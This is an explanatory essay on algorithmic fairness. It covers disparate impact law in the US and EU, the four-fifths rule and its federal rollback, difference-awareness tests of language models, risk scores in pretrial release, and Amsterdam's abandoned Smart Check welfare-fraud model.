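People draw distinctions between one another all the time, and which ones are wrong depends on a society's history, the area of life and who is deciding. The law also varies with context. Federal employment discrimination law applies to employers with at least 15 workers, or 20 in age cases, as Scott, the senior Democrat on the House workforce committee, explains in a letter to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). A firm with 16 workers can therefore break federal law by rejecting someone because of race, but not because of age. People also need context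 to choose between conflicting metrics, since which kind of equality matters most in a given decision can't be determined mathematically.

Fairness is contestable because legislatures, courts and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination. Selbst and colleagues argue that a developer who writes one definition into code takes a side in this dispute without any public process. They draw on Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how new technologies settle into a standard form. At first, different social groups want the technology to solve different problems. "Closure" comes when people agree that the problem is solved, often because a powerful group has declared it solved or redefined it to suit an existing tool. Defining fairness as something a computer can calculate could produce such closure, and companies that sell risk scores have more say in the definition than the people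 they score.

Selbst and colleagues want researchers to ask whose problem each mathematical definition of fairness solves. They don't conclude that researchers should give up such definitions. Developers can rewrite code when the law changes, so the point about contestability is a stronger objection to hiding the choice of definition than to making one.

### One ratio, five causes

Suppose an employer interviews 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.75. Any of the following invented situations could produce it:

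| Cause | What is wrong | Who should act | Would reweighting or group thresholds help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prejudice: 40 people in each group qualify, but a recruiter discards ten of B's applications | The recruiter rejects people because of their group | The employer, by replacing the recruiter and reconsidering the ten | No, because the recruiter can discard the extra applicants too |
| Biased labels: supervisors underrated a quarter of B's good workers, and a model learned from the ratings | The model underestimates applicants from B | The employer and the developer, by finding a better measure of performance | Partly |
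| Needless requirement: a desk job requires a driving licence, which 80 people in A and 60 in B have, and half of them get interviews | The requirement has nothing to do with the job | The employer, by dropping it | They could close the gap but would leave the requirement in place |
| Unequal schooling: 40 people in A and 30 in B have a skill that the job needs | B's members went to worse schools | Mainly governments and schools, though the employer could offer training | They could close the gap only by selecting people who lack the skill |
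| Inaccessible test: B consists of disabled applicants, 25 of whom can't take an online test because it doesn't work with their screen readers | The employer has failed to accommodate a disability | The employer and the company that sells the test | No, because the extra interviews would go to people who could already take the test |

Group thresholds come closest to fixing the problem when the labels are biased. If the supervisors underrated everyone in B to a similar degree, lowering B's threshold until 40 people got interviews would select roughly the right people. If they had mainly underrated mothers, many of the extra interviews would go to other people. Reweighting might not change any decisions, as in the lending example.

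In the driving licence example, a lower threshold for B would give interviews to ten more licence holders but would not help the 20 people in A and 40 in B who have no licence. Dropping the requirement would give all 60 a chance, and if licences are unrelated to ability, the gap would disappear. In the inaccessible test example, 30 of the 75 disabled applicants who could take the test passed, the same 40% rate as in group A. Lowering the pass mark to reach 40 interviews would add ten of those 75 applicants and none of the 25 who use screen readers.

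Other metrics can distinguish some of these causes. An auditor who knows which applicants are qualified can use equal opportunity to detect the prejudiced recruiter, who lets through all of A's qualified applicants but only 75% of B's. But equal opportunity can't distinguish biased labels from unequal schooling. In both cases the employer interviews exactly the people recorded as qualified, so the true positive rate is 100% in each group.

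### The American test for disparate impact

Disparate impact law separates some of these causes by asking why a disparity exists and whether the employer could have avoided it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a test with three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity between protected groups.
2. The defendant can respond that the practice is necessary for a legitimate business goal.
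3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the goal equally well with less disparity.

The employer that requires a driving licence would probably lose at the second step. The employer that requires a real skill would pass that step and lose only if the plaintiff found another way to select skilled workers while excluding fewer people from B. The prejudiced recruiter has committed disparate treatment, which no business reason of this kind can excuse. Employers also have a separate duty to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants.

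Even the first step requires judgement. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a fire service that recruits from all of New York City to staff stations in Brooklyn. A plaintiff who says that it hires too few women could compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a comparison. Plaintiffs must also choose a statistical test, and two reliable tests occasionally give different results.

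### How the four-fifths rule became "disparate impact"

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies with limited resources use it to decide which disparities deserve attention. Neither a ratio below 0.8 nor one above it establishes whether an employer broke the law. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, according to Watkins and colleagues. Selbst and colleagues describe the rule as only the first step of the legal test.

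The employer with a ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule. But with only 100 applicants in each group, a gap of ten points or more would occur about 14% of the time even if both groups had the same chance of selection, so the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Computer scientists turned this screening rule into a metric and named it "disparate impact". Feldman and colleagues, who designed the disparate impact remover, defined it as

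P(D = 1 | minority group) / P(D = 1 | majority group) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and colleagues describe what the definition leaves out of the guideline. Agencies used the guideline to decide what to treat as evidence in employment cases, but under the formula, any dataset below the threshold has disparate impact by definition. The guideline also compares each racial group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while the formula compares a minority with the majority. Suppose an employer selects 30% of the majority and 40% of a minority. Under the guideline, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is a warning sign. Under the formula, it is 40/30, or 1.33, which is not.

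They call this "epistemic trespassing", meaning that experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. The metric has since spread into popular fairness toolkits, where a developer could easily mistake a score above 0.8 for legal clearance. Watkins and colleagues go further and call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact. That claim is too strong to guide employers, because their analysis deliberately leaves out how regulators use the rule, and a regulator's investigation may lead to a case.

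### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of the legal test provides the best defense of debiasing methods against the critique. Developers can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions for particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Some of these models will have smaller gaps between groups than others. If a lender could have used an equally good model with a smaller gap, the disparity was avoidable, and debiasing methods are a systematic way to look for such a model.

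The lending example contains a simple case. Suppose that wrongly approving an applicant costs the lender as much as wrongly refusing one. Approving only the high band gives 136 correct decisions out of 200. Approving the middle band too leaves that total unchanged but raises B's approval rate from half of A's to three-quarters of A's (60% against 80%). The new rule is just as accurate and less unequal, and it doesn't use group membership.

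But an accurate model may not meet the business's needs. If a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, the new rule turns a profit of 24 units into a loss of 16. A court that compared only the models' accuracy would treat the new rule as a less discriminatory alternative despite the loss.

Laufer and colleagues point out another problem with using recorded data to prove that an alternative exists. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly those people in the lender's old records who repaid, and approves the same share of each group among later applicants. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity among later applicants, but it has only memorised the records and would be useless for judging new applicants. Developers normally catch such models by testing them on data they have held back. By the time of a lawsuit, both sides have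 seen all the data, so none is left for this test.

A court therefore has to estimate how the alternative would perform in future. Laufer and colleagues propose a standard of "reasonableness", which includes comparing the alternative's complexity with the original's, because simpler models usually generalise better. A court can't settle this question with a formula, so even the most mathematical part of the doctrine requires judgement.

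Searching through many models can also mislead the firm itself. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of ten percentage points, and a developer tests each on a fresh sample of 500 people per group. The best will appear, by chance, to have a gap of only two or three points. The developer needs new data to check whether the improvement is real.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a less discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. They don't think this excuses firms from looking. Less discriminatory models exist in most reasonable settings, and in some of their tests on real data, generating random alternatives of the same type reduced disparity on new data without lowering performance.

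The law is unsettled on how far a firm must go to find a less discriminatory algorithm. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains that plaintiffs must prove that an alternative exists and would reduce the disparity, but that courts have not agreed on what evidence is enough. Some courts have accepted alternatives that carry administrative costs. Scholars also disagree about whether the plaintiff or the firm should have to search for one.

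These searches usually keep the training data and the label fixed, as Laufer and colleagues do for clarity, but a plaintiff could challenge both. The hospital algorithm became much less biased when its makers changed what it predicted, an option that a search through models trained to predict cost would have missed. Such a search also would not find alternatives such as dropping the driving licence requirement or making the online test work with a screen reader.

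### Whether group thresholds are lawful

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most direct way to close a gap between groups, but it treats people differently because of a protected attribute. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that set a different threshold for each race on such a test would break this rule even if the thresholds made selection rates equal.

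An employer can't always discard a test because of its results. New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after White candidates did much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose a disparate impact case. The exam results later became the benchmark dataset of 118 firefighters that Friedler and colleagues used.

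American law allows some voluntary affirmative action. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on when employers could use it. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Weber* and *Johnson*, the Supreme Court decisions permitting certain plans, still stand. But employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

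An exception also lets lenders run "special purpose" programmes that offer credit to disadvantaged groups. In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) placed new conditions and limits on these programmes (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

Methods that use the protected attribute only in training are harder to classify. Choosing the least unequal of several finished models looks less like disparate treatment than setting a different threshold for each race, but the developer still chooses the model partly for its effect on each group. An opponent could also cite Lipton and colleagues' finding that some group-blind models favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

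### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the CFPB's new credit rule as part of this effort. The rule removed an "effects test" that had been in Regulation B since 1977. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB argues that the credit statute lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination statutes, and that the 1977 regulation relied only on legislative history. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree.

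The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business lending. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unaffected. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) names New Jersey as a state that recognises such claims.

In employment, the EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would stop investigating disparate impact complaints, according to Scott. The Justice Department then attacked the doctrine itself. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported for Courthouse News on an opinion that the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued on 9 June. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It proposes three changes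 to the legal test:

- Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and agencies and courts would presume that selection procedures are related to the job.
- Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not some outside factor or another practice.
- Plaintiffs would have to show that their alternative is equally effective.

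Under this version, the employer that needlessly requires a driving licence might win by saying that staff occasionally drive to meetings. A debiased model that was slightly less accurate than the original would not count as an alternative.

Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact together. They criticised the department for relying on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The department's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts.

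Other agencies followed. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, announced that it had removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations.

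The guidelines stayed in force for private employers because the EEOC had kept its own version, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* pointed out. But by October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind that version to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Rescission would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's regulations. But as Selbst and colleagues had warned when they wrote that "code calcifies", software that implements the rule under the name "disparate impact" would keep producing the same results.

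None of these actions repeals the employment statute. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* noted in August that disparate impact claims remained available under federal and state law. But plaintiffs may find it harder to get the data they need if the EEOC stops requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces. Colorado will require employers to report the same information to the state from July 2027, whatever the federal government does.

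*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the old doctrine suits new hiring tools. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, points out that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can apply that test to a résumé-scoring model without knowing whether anyone intended to discriminate, which is hard to establish when a model has learned its rule from data.

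### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Unlike disparate treatment in the United States, it doesn't require intent, and decision-makers can justify it only under narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Using different thresholds for different groups risks counting as direct discrimination, even if the developer means well. The law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the EU's Court of Justice has rejected automatic and unconditional preferences.

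The test for indirect discrimination resembles the American one in that a rule is not necessary if a less harmful one would serve the same purpose, but it has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Galdón-Clavell, who used the 0.8 threshold in the Barcelona audit, treats it as a benchmark and notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a number.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined decisions by the Court of Justice and national courts in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). They argue that EU law deliberately leaves judges to interpret equality case by case, so it doesn't provide a fixed framework for testing AI systems. A program can calculate the gap in interview rates between men and women, but it can't determine whether the employer's aim justifies the gap, because that depends on the job and on what else the employer could have done.

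Their claim that automation "may be impossible" applies to the legal verdict, not the evidence. They also propose more consistent procedures for identifying and assessing automated discrimination, and want developers to build fairness into systems as far as the law's reliance on context allows. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) reaches a similar view by comparing fairness metrics with the Court's reasoning, and adds that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave their moral assumptions unstated.

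The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build and use high-risk systems, including those for hiring. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against them. It also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric. According to Galdón-Clavell, a simplification package agreed in May 2026 postponed these obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027; ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime.

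### When groups should be treated differently

Most fairness metrics treat any difference between groups as a fault, but the law sometimes requires people to make distinctions. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) tests whether language models recognise such cases. It also reviews 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and finds that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

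Their own collection has eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Half of the questions require distinguishing between two groups, and the other half require treating them alike. Four benchmarks are about facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a particular country. The other four depend on values, such as whether an occupation should make more effort to recruit an underrepresented group.

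Wang and colleagues used two measures. Difference awareness is the share of the first kind of question on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness checks that the model doesn't see differences everywhere:

right group chosen / (right group chosen + any group chosen when both should be treated alike)

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing would score one-third on both.

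In late-2024 tests of ten models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models four kinds of debiasing prompt, such as a request to avoid bias and stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation switched to saying that neither sex was. The exception was the asylum benchmark, possibly because the prompts made models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

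The results on factual questions are the stronger evidence that debiasing can do harm, because the original answers were correct. A lower score on the value questions may only mean that the model's answers differ from the benchmark's on matters of opinion, such as affirmative action. The legal benchmark contains 66 scenarios, each reworded about 15 times. It reflects American law at the end of 2024, so some answers may need revision as the law changes.

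Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer another explanation for the low scores. They suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to do everything in one step. In their method, the model first decides whether group membership should matter in the situation, then uses that decision to answer the question.

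In October 2026 they reported testing ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value benchmarks. The two-step method had the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The alternatives included asking the model to reconsider its answer, defining the two principles for it, and showing it examples from the same benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also searched seven open models for neurons that responded differently depending on whether the researchers told the model that a situation called for equal treatment or for a distinction. Switching off the distinction neurons reduced difference awareness by 17% on average, while switching off the equal-treatment neurons reduced correct answers on equal-treatment questions by 35%. When answering normally, six of the seven models relied more on the equal-treatment neurons in over 70% of scenarios.

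This fits the idea of a shortcut, but the method's higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In the first step, many models almost always decided that group membership mattered. Llama-3-8B did so on at least 98.9% of questions in every benchmark, when it should have done so on 50%. Difference awareness counts only the questions where a distinction is correct, so a model can improve its score by drawing distinctions everywhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may have moved to the first step. They also found that on two of the four benchmarks, supplying the correct first-step decision made little difference to the final answers, and that supplying the wrong one occasionally worked as well or better.

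## How a system changes its setting, and when not to build it

Developers test a model for fairness on records from before anyone used it. Once a court or welfare office adopts the model, its staff and the people it scores may behave differently, and developers can't learn how from the old records. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to anticipate these changes the ripple effect trap. Their solutionism trap concerns the earlier decision of whether to build a model at all.

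### How people respond to a score

Groups that are already competing for power may use a new tool to strengthen their position. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians argued over who would manage the machines and interpret the images. A risk score could start a similar dispute among judges, clerks and technical experts. The score's purpose can also change. A court might adopt it to jail fewer people, and a government elected later might use it to jail more.

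People also game scores. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of the defendant's friends the police have arrested, which gives defendants a reason to lie. A small lie matters most near a cut-off. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 12-question score sheet that Kentucky introduced in 2011, which counted 14 points or more as high risk. A history of drug or alcohol abuse added two points. If officials relied on the defendant's own answer, someone with 15 points could move from high to moderate risk by denying that history.

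A score may also change what a decision-maker is trying to achieve. A sentencing judge may want to punish or rehabilitate the offender, deter crime, or protect the public. Because a risk score measures only the danger of reoffending, Selbst and colleagues worry that judges who use one will neglect the other aims. The field studies below can't test this, since they concern pretrial release.

### Judges in Kentucky

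In June 2011, Kentucky passed a law recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In the preceding months, 90% of cases had such scores, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of them.

If judges had always followed the recommendations, the share of defendants released would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found a larger initial effect on the type of release, with a 13-point rise in release without bail, according to The Intercept (2020). The two figures can differ because some defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. By early 2016, more than half of the 13-point gain had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits, so a study that ended after a few months would have overestimated the lasting effect.

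Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Kentucky calculated risk levels the same way before and after the law, so only the recommendation was new. It applied only to scores below 14, so Albright compared how decisions changed above and below that cut-off in about 142,000 cases. The recommendation made low- and moderate-risk defendants 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.

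Albright attributes this to political cover from the recommendation. If a judge waived bail and the defendant committed a crime, the legislature would now share the blame. However, some judges may have ignored the risk levels until 2011, so the law may also have given them new information. Albright therefore looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all, whom any judge would already have recognised as low risk. They too became 14 to 15 points more likely to avoid money bail, which fits the political explanation.

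The recommendation raised White defendants' chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and White defendants with low or moderate scores received similar treatment.

Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, not because individual judges treated the groups differently. Suppose one county has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and its judge waives bail for an extra 20% of each group. Another county has 300 of each, and its judge waives bail for an extra 5% of each group. Across both counties, the increase is 16.25 percentage points for White defendants and 8.75 for Black defendants, even though neither judge treated the groups differently.

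Albright could not establish why some judges responded less. They may have felt that the recommendation protected them less from blame in more racially mixed places, or they may have differed in experience. In either case, an audit of Kentucky's score would have missed the new gap, because the score had not changed.

### Randomised trials

Kosuke Imai and co-authors have tested a risk score more directly by randomly deciding when judges see it. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn these estimates into a recommendation.

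Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge the PSA only when a case number ended in an even digit. In the preliminary data, the judge required no cash bail in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA (75%) and 705 of 948 with it (74%). The PSA appeared to lead to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men, widening an existing gender gap. It had little effect on racial differences.

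*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated version of these data. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% to 76%, but didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. The results cast doubt on the assumption that judges should defer to the score, because following it automatically would have produced more errors, especially by imposing cash bail on people who would not have reoffended.

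*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, from 9,855 cases in four Utah counties where judges decide from paper files without a hearing. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of the cases. In those cases, judges granted it 20% of the time when they had not seen the recommendation and 28% when they had. Across all cases, release without cash bail rose from 18% to 24%, far more than chance would explain.

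Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by about six points in both Wisconsin and Utah. But when judges disagreed with it, the Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient than the PSA and the Utah judges were usually harsher, so the same instrument affected release differently. A developer could not have predicted this from the PSA alone.

The Utah paper also argues that judges need to know how their decision would change a defendant's risk, which a risk score doesn't measure. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released without bail, so their risk scores are identical. Cash bail would cut that chance to 5% for one and leave it at 30% for the other. Imai and co-authors propose "triage scores" that account for what would happen under each decision, though they have not yet built one for courts to use.

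### Modelling later effects

Some ripple effects can be written into a model. Liu, Dean and colleagues did this for lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default, while people who are refused keep the score they had. A group's average score therefore changes by

Σ (share of group in band s) × (share of band s approved) × [p(s) × gain − (1 − p(s)) × loss]

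where p(s) is the chance that someone in band s repays.

In the lending example, suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score. The lender's original rule approves only B's 20 high-band applicants. To match A's approval rate of 40%, the lender also approves 20 people from B's middle band, half of whom will repay. Whether this helps B depends on how many points a default costs:

| Points lost in a default | Average change for a middle-band borrower | Change in B's average, original rule | Change in B's average, parity rule |
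|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +12.5 | +10 | +12.5 |
| 75 | 0 | +9 | +9 |
| 150 | −37.5 | +6 | −1.5 |

The same parity rule helps group B in the top row, does nothing for it in the middle row and harms it in the bottom row. With a loss of 150 points, ten of the extra borrowers gain 75 points each and ten lose 150 each, so together they lose more than the high band gains.

Parity can help when the lender requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to benefit from a loan. Suppose the lender breaks even at a two-thirds chance of repayment, as in earlier sections. If repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 50, borrowers gain on average whenever their chance of repayment is above 40%. The lender then refuses people with chances between 40% and two-thirds, whom a loan would help on average. If defaulting instead lowers the score by 150 points, borrowers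 also need a two-thirds chance to break even, and the lender's most profitable rule is the best one for B's average score.

Liu and colleagues found that equal opportunity can also help or harm, depending on the groups' scores. Fairness rules helped in more situations when the scores underestimated the disadvantaged group.

This is a useful reply to the critique because it shows researchers can study a feedback effect before anyone gets a loan. But the model covers only one round of lending and one consequence. It leaves out what people do with the money, how other lenders react and whether applicants learn to game the score. The modeller also has to know roughly how each outcome affects a borrower. Credit bureaus have records of that, but before 2011 nobody had records of how Kentucky's judges would respond to the recommendation, because it did not yet exist. A modeller could have included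 a term for judges' compliance but would have had to guess its value in each county.

### When not to build

Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which more modelling cannot fix a project. In one, people disagree about what would be fair, or their views are changing, as in the formalism trap. In the other, the setting is too complex to model because it depends on things nobody can measure, such as future politics. Approximations are then as likely to make matters worse as better.

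In their bail example, a designer should ask whether missing a court date shows an intention to flee or is mostly a sign of poverty, and whether judges are elected and respond to political pressure. The designer should also consider policies that would make a score unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default.

Disagreement about what is fair is, on its own, a weak reason not to build a system. People disagree about fairness in almost every important public decision, and they will go on disagreeing if officials decide without a model. The disagreement is a better reason to settle the system's aim publicly before development starts. Complexity is a stronger objection, but an organisation may have to run a trial to find out that a setting is too complex, as Amsterdam did.

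### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The Netherlands was then learning that its national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. It later gave several versions of its model to journalists, who told the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

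Caseworkers already screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to replace the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of them. The city predicted the change would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

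The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model whose predictions staff could explain, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city would refer anyone with a score above 0.56 to an investigator.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, objected. It persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

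The results for the original model, published in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, show how much depended on the choice of metric:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
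| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Equalising this share does not equalise the false positive rates, which are in the third row. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city would have met its target, but the false positive rates would have been about 28% and 37%. A non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have been more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch one.

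The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. When the test revealed a bias against migrants, the city reweighted its training data to weaken the link between nationality and the label. It also calculated who had been wrongly flagged by its caseworkers:

| Process | Nationality | Sex |
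|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged | Women more likely |
| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely; non-Western nationals nearly twice as likely as Western ones | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Nearly equal | Men still more likely |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch applicants more likely | Women 22% more likely |

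In testing, the reweighted model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the groups now differed more on the measure in the last row of the metrics table, and the existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. The impossibility results rule out satisfying all the metrics at once, but a better model can sometimes narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in saying that such side effects are mathematically inevitable.

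The pilot used nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, dates it from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. An enforcement officer checked each flag before any full investigation, and someone else made the final decision on benefits. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with errors. The groups it wrongly flagged most often had also changed, as the last row of the table above shows.

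In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. He later said continuing would have been hard to justify after the pilot had shown such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months of testing.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thought the idea was wrong from the start. He had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off, and that the city would struggle to detect this. He suggested that the city instead look for people entitled to benefits who had not applied. Members of the Participation Council wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants.

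The council's scepticism may be typical of people who receive benefits. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Recipients were less willing than others to accept more wrongful rejections in return for faster AI decisions. Other people overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A city that relied on the average opinion of its residents would probably have underestimated the opposition among recipients.

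Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the project meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times. Most of what is known about this bias comes from the city's own comparison, which relied on other officials' judgement to identify caseworkers' mistakes.

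### Why the pilot failed

The training data explains the large number of flags. More than half of its cases were labelled as worth investigating, because they came from people who were already under suspicion, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in general. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants needed investigating, and the two populations were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to odds of (0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93), or about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To flag only people whose real chance was above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it.

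The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city did not reweight by sex, and the same model still went from wrongly flagging more men in testing to wrongly flagging more women in the pilot.

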